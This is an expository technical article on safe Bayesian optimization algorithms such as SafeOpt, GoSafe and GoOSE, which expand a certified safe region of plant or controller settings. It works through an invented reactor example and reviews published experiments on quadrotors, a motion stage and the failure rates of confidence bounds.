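# Safe exploration algorithms that grow a safe region from data, and their assumption that the plant and its crew do not change

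## Learning on a running plant without unsafe trials

Safe exploration is the problem, in machine learning and control engineering, of learning about a system by acting on it while avoiding actions that could do serious harm. One family of algorithms starts from an initial safe set, a few settings that engineers already know to be safe. The algorithm measures the system at those settings, works out from the readings which other settings must also be safe, then tries some of those and measures again. This enlarges the certified safe set, the settings that the algorithm's assumptions and data imply are safe with high probability. The best-known algorithm of this kind is SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. They proved that it will probably never try an unsafe setting, provided that a setting that was safe when measured stays safe.

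### The problem

Operators have good reason to experiment on plants that already work. DeepMind, Google and the building-management firm Trane let a learning controller run two commercial cooling facilities and cut energy use by about 9% and 13%, according to *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). One of the difficulties was keeping the equipment within its limits. No model of a plant is exact, so an optimizer eventually has to try new settings on the plant itself, some of which cause damage, without anyone knowing exactly which ones.

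Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, separate safety constraints from ordinary feasibility constraints by the consequences of violating them. An unsafe trial breaks a machine or injures someone, while an infeasible one gives a useless result. The safety function is also a black box whose value at a setting is learned only during or after the trial. Kim and colleagues add a failure budget, the number of unsafe trials allowed before a search counts as failed. A crashed simulation does little harm, so its budget can be generous. SafeOpt and related algorithms work with a budget of zero.

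The task is to find the setting $x$ with the highest performance $f(x)$ while every trial $x_1, x_2, \dots$ satisfies $g(x_t) \ge 0$. The function $g$ is called the safety function, and its value at a setting is the safety margin there. Most methods use Bayesian optimization, which fits a probabilistic model to the trials so far and uses it to choose the next one. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two versions. Constrained Bayesian optimization may break the constraints during the search as long as the final answer satisfies them, while safe Bayesian optimization must satisfy them at every trial. The paper's example of the safe version is a chemical reactor whose temperature must never pass a critical value. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle brought the safe version to process plants, where both the objective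 and the constraints are unknown and must be learned from plant measurements (*A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development*, 2026).

The initial safe set usually comes from experience. In the telecommunications networks studied in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), experts choose it from configurations already in use. The search can find only the best setting it can reach from that set, so it will miss a better one that lies beyond an unsafe region.

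The example from here on is an invented plant with one setpoint $x$, a feed rate between 0 and 10. The safety margin $g(x)$ is the reactor's temperature limit minus the highest temperature it reaches at that feed rate, in tens of degrees. A margin of 1.5 leaves fifteen degrees to spare, and a negative margin means overheating. Nobody knows $g$, but the engineers know that the plant has run safely at $x = 4$ for years, so that setting is the initial safe set. They are also confident that the margin changes by at most 0.5 per unit of $x$.

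### Predicting the margin at an untried setting

To judge whether $x = 6$ is safe before trying it, an algorithm needs an estimate of $g(6)$ and a measure of how wrong that estimate could be. Gaussian process regression provides both. It starts from a probability distribution over whole curves, in which, for example, smooth curves are more likely than jagged ones. Each reading makes the curves that pass far from it improbable. The curves that remain plausible form a band, narrow near the settings with readings and wide elsewhere. The centre of the band at $x$ is the posterior mean $\mu_t(x)$, and the posterior standard deviation $\sigma_t(x)$ measures the band's width there.

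The kernel $k(x, x')$ determines how far a reading at one setting bears on another. It is the covariance that the model assigns to the margins at $x$ and $x'$ before any data arrive. For the invented plant, take the common squared exponential kernel with a length scale of 4:

$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\cdot 4^2}\right)$$

The correlation between the margins at two feed rates is 1 when the rates are equal, about 0.88 when they are two units apart and about 0.32 when they are six units apart. Nearby feed rates therefore have similar margins.

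After $t$ trials at settings $x_1, \dots, x_t$ with noisy readings $y_t = (y_1, \dots, y_t)$, the formulas, which Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) set out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, are

$$\mu_t(x) = k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y_t$$

$$\sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_t(x)$$

The vector $k_t(x)$ holds the kernel values between $x$ and each tried setting, and the matrix $K_t$ holds those between each pair of tried settings. $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the readings, whose weights depend on how similar each tried setting is to $x$ and on how much the readings duplicate one another. The variance is the original uncertainty minus the part that the readings remove.

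Suppose the operators take one reading at $x = 4$, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and get 1.5. The formulas then give:

| Setting $x$ | Mean $\mu$ | Std. deviation $\sigma$ | $\mu - 2\sigma$ | $\mu + 2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.49 | 0.10 | 1.29 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.44 | 0.26 | 0.91 | 1.97 |
| 6 | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 2.27 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.69 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.95 | −1.41 | 2.37 |

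At $x = 6$, even the lower end of the band is above zero. At $x = 8$, the best guess is nine degrees, but the band reaches well below zero, so a cautious algorithm does not try that point.

The factor of 2 in the table is a convenience. A safety proof needs confidence bounds that hold at all settings and after every trial at once, and it gets them by replacing the 2 with a larger quantity $\beta_t$:

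$$\Pr\big[\,|g(x)-\mu_t(x)| \le \beta_t\,\sigma_t(x)\ \text{for all } x \text{ and } t\,\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

A common choice is $\beta_t = \|g\|_k + R\sqrt{2(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta))}$, which is valid under technical conditions on the noise and the kernel. Here $\delta$ is the accepted probability of error, $R$ bounds the size of the noise, and $\gamma_{t-1}$ is the most information that $t-1$ readings could give about $g$. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues stress that the probability refers only to the noise in the data. The function $g$ is unknown but fixed.

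The remaining term, $\|g\|_k$, is the norm of $g$ in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which consists of sums of scaled copies of the kernel centred at different settings, and the limits of such sums. The norm is small for a gentle curve and large for a curve with high peaks or rapid wiggles, so an upper bound on it limits how complicated $g$ may be. Engineers have to supply that bound in advance. If they set it to 2 for the invented plant, $\beta_t$ is at least 2, and the noise term raises it further. Stenger and colleagues note that most practical applications skip the formula and fix $\beta$ at a constant such as 2 or 3, which often invalidates the proof.

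A Lipschitz constant is easier to picture because it caps how fast a function can change, here at 0.5 of margin per unit of feed rate. If the margin at $x = 4$ is at least 1.29, then at $x = 6$ it is at least $1.29 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0.29$, and it cannot reach zero before $x = 6.58$. This argument uses the kernel only to bound the margin at $x = 4$, and the Lipschitz constant extends that bound to other feed rates.

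A limit on the RKHS norm can imply a limit on the Lipschitz constant. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, restates the classic result that the RKHS norm is itself a Lipschitz constant if distance is measured by the kernel metric, $d_k(x,x') = \sqrt{k(x,x) + k(x',x') - 2k(x,x')}$. For the squared exponential kernel above, $d_k(x,x')$ is never more than $|x-x'|/4$, so a norm of at most 2 implies a change of at most $2/4 = 0.5$ per unit, which is the engineers' figure. But Fiedler also shows that even a Lipschitz continuous kernel does not guarantee that the functions in its space are Lipschitz continuous in ordinary distance, which is why some algorithms assume both limits separately.

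### Three kinds of guarantee

Researchers use "safe" for guarantees of very different strength. SafeOpt guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, none of its trials has a negative margin. Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026) adopt the same standard in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, which requires the process to stay within its limits at all future steps with probability at least $1-\delta$.

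A weaker guarantee limits the long-run share of steps that violate a safety limit. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes constraints on the mean of a cost. If the cost is 1 for each violation and 0 for each safe step, the mean is the share of steps with a violation, and the guarantee is that this share settles at or below some level $\alpha$.

Much of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a course of action from rewards, instead limits the expected total cost, $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t c(x_t)\big] \le d$, where $c(x_t)$ is the cost of trial $x_t$. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count this among the most popular formulations, partly because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward.

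In campaigns of 1,000 trials on the invented plant, the every-step guarantee with $\delta = 0.05$ means that on average at least 95 campaigns in 100 pass without overheating, but it doesn't limit the number of overheatings in the others. A limit of $\alpha = 0.05$ on the share of violations allows 50 overheatings in one campaign. If each overheating counts as 1 and the expected total per campaign may not exceed 1, 99 campaigns with no overheatings and one with 100 meet the limit exactly. Only the every-step guarantee addresses the danger to a reactor that a single overheating can wreck. A limit on the share of violations suits harms that a plant can absorb, such as a batch that misses its specification.

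Wachi and colleagues relate the expected-cost and every-step guarantees using the fact that the probability of at least one violation is never greater than the expected number of violations. If the expected number of overheatings in a campaign is at most 0.05, the chance of any overheating is at most 5%. If the limit on the expected number is 1 or more, this gives no useful bound on that chance.

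A safety guarantee that holds "with high probability" does not always apply to every step. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy tried during learning keeps its expected cost within the limit. A single run of such a policy can still exceed that limit.

### What it means for a plant not to change

The function $g(x)$ in these formulas does not depend on time, so a reading's age does not affect its weight in the posterior mean. This is the stationarity assumption: the safety function, the dynamics (how the plant responds to its controls) and the means of recovery, such as a backup controller or a trained crew, do not change over time. Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, formalize this assumption for the functions being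 learned. They add time as a second input to the safety function, giving $g(x,t)$ in the notation used here, and call the problem stationary over an interval if $g(x,t_1) = g(x,t_2)$ for every setting and any two moments in that interval. Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2023), in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, point out that SafeOpt and its variants all assume that safe decisions remain safe, and that wear or a change in operation can make this false.

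*Convergence rates of non-stationary and deep Gaussian process regression* (2023) defines a stationary kernel as one that depends only on the difference between two inputs. With a single setpoint, the kernel depends only on the distance between them. The squared exponential kernel is stationary because it gives feed rates 1 and 3 the same covariance as 7 and 9. Despite the name, this property has no bearing on whether the plant ages. Li and colleagues model a changing plant with a kernel that multiplies a squared exponential in the setting by a squared exponential in time. That kernel is stationary, but the safety function it describes drifts. Conversely, a plant that never changes may need a non-stationary kernel if its safety margin varies slowly at low feed rates and steeply at high ones.

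Real process plants change for ordinary reasons. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) lists sensor drift, new feedstock, maintenance and switches of control policy, any of which can bias a validated model. New samples, laboratory analysis and retraining may take hours or days, during which the biased estimates can feed into control and alarms. Sensor drift is a particular problem for a safe exploration algorithm, because the measured margin may change when the true margin has not.

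The pace and pattern of a change matter as much as its cause. In gradual drift, the plant's properties change far more slowly than the process itself, which is how *Staying Alive* (Hammond, Soderstrom and colleagues, 2025) defines drift. A sorbent that wears out is a typical case. *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption* (Rebello, Fontana and colleagues, 2026) simulates one in a unit that separates methane from carbon dioxide by holding the carbon dioxide on a solid at high pressure and releasing it at low pressure. As the solid loses capacity, the methane becomes less pure at unchanged settings. On the invented plant, fouling of the cooling surfaces might reduce the margin by 0.02 every week, so a setting with a margin of 0.3 would have none left after fifteen weeks.

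An abrupt change happens between one trial and the next. Rebello and colleagues also raised the share of carbon dioxide in the feed from 0.40 to 0.50 in a single step, and methane purity at the operating point then in use fell from 92.3% to 76.9%. The purity limit was a product specification, but a safety margin can disappear in the same way. All readings from before the change immediately become stale data, meaning they no longer describe the present system.

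Some conditions recur, and *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021) gives seasonal influence as its example. A plant that cools itself with river water has less margin every summer and regains it every autumn. An algorithm that relies on last winter's readings in July will overestimate the margin, but by December those readings may again be the best data it has. An operator who deleted them in summer would have to measure the winter margins again.

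## How SafeOpt enlarges a certified safe set

Confidence bounds and a Lipschitz constant can certify a few settings around a known safe one. SafeOpt repeats that inference after every trial, choosing each trial either to enlarge the certified safe set or to find the best setting inside it. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) was motivated by medical uses, such as choosing electrode configurations for spinal cord stimulation, where a bad choice can be painful.

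This version of SafeOpt has one unknown function, the performance $f(x)$, and counts a setting as safe if its performance is at least a threshold $h$. The safety function is then $g(x) = f(x) - h$, so the same readings can be used to estimate both. The candidate settings form a finite list $D$. For the invented plant, let $D$ be the 51 feed rates from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.2, and suppose for now that the operators only want the feed rate with the largest safety margin.

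### One round of the search

At the start of round $t$, SafeOpt uses the readings from earlier rounds to compute a confidence interval for the margin at every setting:

$$Q_t(x) = \big[\mu_{t-1}(x) - \beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x),\ \ \mu_{t-1}(x) + \beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)\big]$$

It then intersects this interval with all the earlier ones, keeping only the values that every round has allowed:

$$C_t(x) = C_{t-1}(x) \cap Q_t(x)$$

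Before any readings, $C_0(x)$ is $[0, \infty)$ for settings in the initial safe set $S_0$ and the whole number line for all others. The lower and upper ends of $C_t(x)$ are the bounds $\ell_t(x)$ and $u_t(x)$. Because each new interval is intersected with the earlier ones, lower bounds never fall and upper bounds never rise during the search.

The Lipschitz constant $L$ carries these bounds to other settings. With $d(x,x')$ as the distance between two settings, the new certified safe set is

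$$S_t = \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \big\{x' \in D : \ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge 0\big\}$$

SafeOpt adds a setting $x'$ to the set if some certified setting $x$ has enough guaranteed margin to cover the largest possible fall from $x$ to $x'$.

Suppose the engineers of the invented plant doubt their limit of 2 on the norm of $g$ and raise it to 4.5, but keep the Lipschitz constant of 0.5, which they have separate reasons to trust. With $\delta = 0.05$, the multiplier $\beta_t$ is then about 4.9 for the first readings. After the first reading, the lower bound at $x = 4$ is 1.0, compared with 1.29 under a multiplier of 2. SafeOpt therefore certifies every feed rate within $1.0/0.5 = 2$ units of 4, from 2 to 6.

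With the Gaussian process alone, SafeOpt would have certified only the feed rates from 3 to 5. At $x = 6$, the Gaussian process's lower bound is about −1.0, so the certificate for that setting depends entirely on the Lipschitz constant.

SafeOpt next has to decide which certified setting to try. It considers two groups of candidates. The expanders are certified settings whose measurement could enlarge the certified safe set. To find them, the algorithm asks what would follow if the true margin at $x$ turned out to equal its upper bound:

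$$G_t = \big\{x \in S_t : u_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge 0 \ \text{for some } x' \in D \setminus S_t\big\}$$

The potential maximizers are the certified settings that could still be the best. A setting stays in this group as long as its upper bound is no lower than the highest lower bound in the set:

$$M_t = \big\{x \in S_t : u_t(x) \ge \max_{x' \in S_t} \ell_t(x')\big\}$$

SafeOpt tries the setting with the widest interval, $u_t(x) - \ell_t(x)$, from the two groups together. On the invented plant, the two ends of the certified set, $x = 2$ and $x = 6$, are tied for widest. Suppose the algorithm tries $x = 6$ and the reading is 0.87. The lower bound at $x = 6$ becomes 0.4, which covers another $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$ units, so the upper end of the certified safe set moves out to 6.8. The new reading would also reduce the lower bound at $x = 4$ from 1.0 to 0.99, but the intersection keeps the earlier value.

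SafeOpt tries expanders because a search that looks only for high performance can stall. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tries the certified setting with the highest upper bound on performance. They ran both for 100 trials on 100 random functions over a 50-by-50 grid, starting from 100 different safe points on each. Both rarely sampled below the threshold. SafeOpt came closer to the reachable optimum on average, because the simpler rule sometimes ignored mediocre settings at the edge of the certified set and so never found the better ones beyond them.

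### What the theorem guarantees

Even perfect measurement at every certified setting would not let SafeOpt certify every safe setting. To describe how far it can get, Sui and colleagues define the settings that one step of reasoning could add to a set $S$ if the margins inside $S$ were known to within an error $\varepsilon$:

$$R_\varepsilon(S) = S \cup \big\{x \in D : g(x') - \varepsilon - L\,d(x',x) \ge 0 \ \text{for some } x' \in S\big\}$$

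Repeating this step from $S_0$ until it adds nothing more gives the reachable safe region, $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$. The theorem's benchmark for the search is $f^*_\varepsilon$, the best performance inside this region.

The theorem assumes that the initial safe set really is safe, that $L$ is a valid Lipschitz constant, that the norm of the function stays within its stated limit, and that the noise is bounded and averages zero. Both of the following then hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$:

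- **Safety:** $g(x_t) \ge 0$ for every trial $t \ge 1$.
- **Near-optimality:** $f(\hat x_t) \ge f^*_\varepsilon - \varepsilon$ for every $t \ge t^*$, where $\hat x_t$ is the certified setting with the highest lower bound on performance.

The number of trials $t^*$ is the smallest whole number that satisfies

$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}^2\,\gamma_{t^*}} \ \ge\ \frac{C_1\big(|\bar R_0(S_0)| + 1\big)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C_1 = \frac{8}{\log(1+\sigma_n^{-2})}$$

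Here $|\bar R_0(S_0)|$ is the number of settings that would be reachable if measurements were exact, $\sigma_n$ is the noise level, and $\gamma$ is the information term in the formula for $\beta_t$. The original paper writes the multiplier of $\sigma$ as $\beta_t^{1/2}$, so its $\beta_t$ is $\beta_t^2$ here. The required number of trials increases at least fourfold when the tolerated error $\varepsilon$ is halved and roughly doubles when the number of reachable settings doubles.

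The formula is close to useless for planning. With 30 reachable feed rates on the invented plant, a noise level of 0.1 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, which is one degree, the right-hand side is about 5,400. After a million readings, $\beta^2$ is about 25 and $\gamma$ is at least 9, so $t^*$ exceeds a million. Actual searches stop far sooner. SafeOpt can stop as soon as the widest interval among the expanders and potential maximizers is no wider than $\varepsilon$, because the near-optimality guarantee already holds at that point.

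The original choice of $\beta_t$ is even more cautious. It includes the term $300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta)$, which would raise the multiplier of $\sigma$ on the invented plant above 100 after a single reading. The lower bound at $x = 4$ would stay at zero, and the certified set would not grow until the operators repeated the measurement many times. Later work replaced this formula with much tighter ones.

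### Why the theorem holds

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, give the full proof for a version of SafeOpt with several safety functions. The proof starts from the event that every confidence interval contains the true value in every round. This event has probability at least $1-\delta$, and the rest of the proof is deterministic given that it holds.

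Safety follows by induction. The settings in $S_0$ are safe by assumption. If $x$ enters the certified set in round $t$, some setting $z$ in the previous set certified it, and

$$0 \le \ell_t(z) - L\,d(z,x) \le g(z) - L\,d(z,x) \le g(x)$$

The first inequality is the rule for entering the set. The second holds because the lower bound at $z$ is at most the true margin there, and the third follows from the definition of a Lipschitz constant. SafeOpt tries only certified settings, so it never tries an unsafe one.

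Near-optimality takes longer. Consider a stretch of rounds, beginning at round $t_0$, in which the certified set does not grow. The groups of expanders and potential maximizers can then only shrink, because lower bounds rise and upper bounds fall. SafeOpt keeps measuring the most uncertain member, and the total information available from the readings is limited, so the widest interval must narrow:

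$$u_t(x_t) - \ell_t(x_t) \ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{C_1\,\beta_t^2\,\gamma_t}{t - t_0}}$$

After roughly $C_1\beta^2\gamma/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, every interval in the two groups is narrower than $\varepsilon$. Suppose one step of $R_\varepsilon$ could still add a setting $x$, based on a certified setting $z$. Then $z$ is an expander, since its upper bound is at least its true margin. Its interval is therefore narrower than $\varepsilon$, so its lower bound is at least $g(z) - \varepsilon$, which is enough to certify $x$. So the certified set must grow within that many rounds unless it already contains all of $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$.

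The set can grow only a limited number of times, because it never leaves $\bar R_0(S_0)$ and each growth adds at least one setting. Multiplying the length of a stretch by the maximum number of stretches gives the condition on $t^*$. By the end, the intervals of the potential maximizers are also narrower than $\varepsilon$, so the setting with the highest lower bound is at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the best.

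### Safe settings beyond an unsafe gap

Suppose the invented plant overheats at feed rates between 7.5 and 8.5, where a hot spot forms in the reactor, and is safe again from 8.5 to 10. Starting from $x = 4$, SafeOpt will never reach the upper safe region. The margin is zero at 7.5, so at any feed rate $x$ below that it is at most $0.5 \times (7.5 - x)$. Dividing this margin by the Lipschitz constant, 0.5, gives a distance of at most $7.5 - x$, so SafeOpt can certify settings only up to 7.5. More readings do not help, because this limit would hold even if the operators knew every margin below 7.5 exactly.

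The same argument works with several setpoints, since a straight line between settings on opposite sides of the gap has to pass through a point where the margin is zero. But with more than one setpoint, the search can sometimes go around the gap. If extra coolant removes the hot spot, SafeOpt could raise the coolant flow, increase the feed rate and then reduce the flow again, as long as every step is safe. Engineers can also include one safe setting from each region in the initial safe set.

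The certified set does not reach even the near edge of the gap. To certify the next feed rate, 0.2 away, SafeOpt needs a lower bound on the margin of at least 0.1. If the margins are known only to within 0.1, SafeOpt is guaranteed to progress only where the true margin is at least 0.2, or two degrees.

GoSafe is a variant that can cross such gaps. It applies to robots and other systems whose state can be measured throughout a trial. When local expansion stalls, GoSafe starts a trial at an uncertified setting, perhaps far from the certified set. If the state approaches the edge of the region from which a known controller can still recover, GoSafe switches to that controller. If the trial ends without a switch, the setting joins the certified set and a new region can grow around it. At the invented plant, operators would set the feed rate to 9, watch the temperature and return the rate to 4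 if the temperature climbed too far.

GoSafe relies on a backup policy, which is a controller, procedure or crew that can bring the system to safety from its current state. Its guarantee fails if the backup policy is too slow or no longer works. SafeOpt needs no backup policy because its guarantee rules out dangerous trials in advance.

### Several constraints, and a quadrotor that crashed

Treating performance and safety as one function is rarely realistic. The operators of a reactor want throughput, and the temperature margin is a separate matter. SafeOpt-MC, the version for multiple constraints that Berkenkamp and colleagues introduced in the 2016 paper, has a performance function $f$ and $q$ safety functions $g_1, \dots, g_q$, each with its own confidence intervals. A setting is certified only if every safety function allows it:

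$$S_t = \bigcap_{i=1}^{q}\ \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \big\{x' \in D : \ell^i_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge 0\big\}$$

Different certified settings may show that a new setting is safe for different constraints. For example, a feed rate of 5 might show that 6 is safe for temperature, while 5.6 shows that 6 is safe for pressure. The algorithm next tries the candidate with the widest interval for any of the $q+1$ functions. The theorem has the same form, except that the information term becomes $\gamma_{(q+1)t}$, because each trial now produces $q+1$ readings. The same paper extends the method to conditions that operators can measure but not choose, such as a robot's battery level.

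Practical versions usually drop the Lipschitz constant $L$, because the algorithm may try unsafe settings if $L$ is set too low and explores very little if it is set too high. They rely on the kernel instead and certify a setting when the Gaussian process's lower bound there is at least zero. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that this version is still safe with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the confidence bounds are valid, but they note that it is harder to prove that it explores the whole reachable region. Finding the expanders also takes more computing, because for each certified setting the algorithm adds a hypothetical measurement equal to the upper bound and checks whether the updated model would certify any new settings.

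Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) tested this version in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, using a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small helicopter with four rotors. They tuned two gains of the controller that moves the drone sideways, choosing from 10,000 combinations, some of which were certain to cause a crash. In each trial the drone had to move one metre, and the performance measure combined position error, speed, tilt and control effort over five seconds. A combination counted as safe if it did not perform significantly worse than the initial controller, which was stable but sluggish. They fixed the multiplier $\beta$ at 2.

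None of the 30 flights fell below the threshold. The first three stayed close to the initial gains, the next ones spread across the safe region, and the last ones clustered around the best gains, which produced a fast and smooth response. Ordinary Bayesian optimization would have started with a pair of gains that makes the drone unstable.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. If the flights had been independent, 30 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10% per flight. Berkenkamp and colleagues also say that a constant $\beta$, such as the 2 used here, roughly limits the probability of failure in each trial, not over the whole search.

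In the 2016 paper, the researchers used the same type of drone but tuned a more sophisticated controller, whose settings were a time constant and a damping ratio. They scored it by position error alone and again defined safety as adequate performance. The search moved towards very short time constants, which reduce the error but also amplify measurement noise, and the drone crashed. The researchers stopped the experiment and added a second safety function, 0.5 radians per second minus the highest angular velocity during the flight. With this constraint, the search stayed within the limits and improved the controller by raising the damping ratio instead.

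The theorem's guarantee covers only the quantities that engineers choose as safety functions, so the crash did not contradict it. Position error was a poor stand-in for stability, and no confidence bound on position error could have shown that.

### Other rules for choosing the next trial

SafeOpt runs many of its trials at the edge of the certified set, even where good settings are unlikely. Several variants still certify settings as safe but use the certification differently.

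StageOpt, from *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018), expands the safe set first and then optimizes performance. It measures expanders for a fixed number of rounds or until their margins are known to within $\varepsilon$. It then repeatedly tries the certified setting with the highest upper bound on performance, $\mu_{t-1}(x) + \beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)$. An operator can schedule the expansion as a separate campaign, but the search does not concentrate on performance until that campaign ends.

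SafeOpt and StageOpt both guarantee a good final setting but don't limit how much performance is lost during the search, which matters on a plant that has to earn money in the meantime. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) bounds the cumulative regret, which is the total shortfall from the best safe setting over all trials. Its algorithm, SGP-UCB, first tries random settings from the initial safe set, then chooses the certified setting with the highest upper bound on performance. The average shortfall per trial tends to zero as the trials accumulate, provided the random phase lasts long enough to certify the best setting from readings taken inside the initial safe set alone. This is difficult if that set is small and the best setting is far away.

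A wide confidence interval is also an imperfect guide to what a measurement will reveal about safety. If the sensors are much noisier at some settings than at others, the most uncertain setting may be one where a reading teaches very little. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, therefore choose trials by the information they are expected to provide. For any setting $z$, the model gives a probability $p$ that $z$ is unsafe. The uncertainty about whether it is safe is the entropy

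$$H(z) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

which is highest, at about 0.69, when $p$ is one half. After the first reading on the invented plant, the model gives $x = 10$ a 31% chance of being unsafe and therefore an entropy of 0.62. For $x = 6$ the chance is 0.3% and the entropy 0.02. The algorithm calculates how much a reading at each certified setting $x$ would reduce the entropy at each $z$ on average, and scores $x$ by the largest reduction. A second score measures how much the reading would reveal about the best achievable performance. The next trial is the setting with the highest value on either score.

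The second score, information about the optimum, is not enough by itself. In an example from Bottero and colleagues, a search guided only by this score settles at one end of the certified set, while the true safe optimum lies beyond the other end. They prove that a search using both scores reaches a near-optimal safe setting. Their method needs no Lipschitz constant or grid. They instead define the reachable region through the Gaussian process, as the settings that every model with valid confidence bounds would eventually certify.

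GoOSE, short for goal-oriented safe exploration, expands the certified set only where needed. Kim and colleagues class it as an add-on because it can add safety to an optimizer that has no safety rules of its own. The optimizer proposes a setting that might be safe according to the upper bounds. If the setting is already certified, GoOSE tries it. Otherwise, GoOSE measures expanders that could help certify the setting, until it is either certified or ruled out. If the optimizer of the invented plant proposed a feed rate of 7, GoOSE would take readings near 6 and none at the lower end of the certified set.

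In *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023), Zagorowska, König and colleagues tuned four controller gains on an industrial motion stage, a machine that positions parts with sub-micrometre precision. They compared four methods: the usual SafeOpt, which checks every point on a grid; a version that replaces the grid with numerical optimization; GoOSE; and the manufacturer's automatic tuner. They then measured the position error of each solution at ten places on the stage.

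| Method | Trials | Run time (minutes) | Average position error (scaled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt on a grid | 50 (stopped early) | 253 | 136.7 |
| SafeOpt without a grid | 100 | 37 | 23.3 |
| GoOSE | 100 | 18 | 31.7 |
| Manufacturer's tuner | not applicable | 2 | 52.6 |

GoOSE took half as long as the grid-free SafeOpt, mostly because it spent little time on expanders, but SafeOpt's wider exploration found better gains. The grid version of SafeOpt did worse than the manufacturer's tuner, since it could choose only grid points and a single round eventually took 20 minutes. Most of that time went into searching for expanders, which requires updating the model with an imaginary reading for every certified point. The computation grows quickly with the number of settings to tune, because a grid with 100 values per setting has 10,000 points for two settings and 100 million for four.

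## Why the guarantee can fail on an unchanging plant

Even on a plant that never changes, SafeOpt can certify a setting that overheats the reactor if its confidence intervals are too narrow. Their width depends on the multiplier $\beta_t$, which is hard to set correctly.

### Why researchers guess the multiplier

The formula for $\beta_t$ requires the noise level and a bound on the norm of the safety function. Engineers can estimate the noise level by repeating a reading at a safe setting, but the bound is much harder to find. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical expressions for the norm and found none that engineers could use to calculate a bound from what they realistically know about a plant. Engineers may know how steeply the temperature can rise with the feed rate, but a limit on the slope does not limit the norm, because a tiny, rapid ripple can stay within the slope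 limit and still have an enormous norm.

Readings can only give a lower bound on the norm. The invented plant gave readings of 1.5 at a feed rate of 4 and 0.87 at 6. If both are exact, any curve through them has a norm of at least 1.8. The true norm could be 4.5 or 45, since a narrow spike between the two feed rates would raise it without changing either reading.

A very high guess can make the intervals so wide that the algorithm never certifies anything new. Researchers have instead fixed $\beta$ at 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a proven value.

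### How often a multiplier of 2 fails

Fiedler and colleagues first tested the confidence bounds on their own. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and, for each, 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings. They fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each data set and checked whether the band of two standard deviations contained the whole function. On average, the band failed for 2,727 of a function's 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions.

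The largest standard deviation possible with that average is about 4,450. The actual value is so close to this maximum that the band must have almost always held for most functions and almost always failed for many of the others. An engineer has one plant, and so one function, and cannot tell in advance which kind it is.

A band that misses the function somewhere does not always lead to an unsafe trial, so the researchers also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. They gave it the correct kernel and a Lipschitz constant about 10% above the true one. They set each safety threshold a little below the function's average value, so part of the range was unsafe. They compared the constant multiplier with a proven formula for $\beta_t$, using $\delta = 0.01$ and setting the norm bound $B$ to a quarter of its correct value, the correct value, and twice the correct value.

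| | $\beta = 2$ | $B = 2.5$ | $B = 10$ (true norm) | $B = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unsafe trial, average | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0 | 0 |
| Runs with an unsafe trial, worst function | 28.62% | 13.38% | 0 | 0 |
| Runs that never got started | 1.9% | 3.2% | 30.4% | 68.3% |
| Final performance, as a share of the best possible | 88.8% | 88.8% | 82.5% | 76.7% |

The guarantee is supposed to hold for every function, and $\delta = 0.01$ allows unsafe trials in 1% of runs. With $B = 2.5$, the average failure rate looks acceptable, but the rate on the worst function was thirteen times the limit. The correct bound prevented all unsafe trials, but the search often could not begin. Doubling the bound for extra caution stopped about two runs in three.

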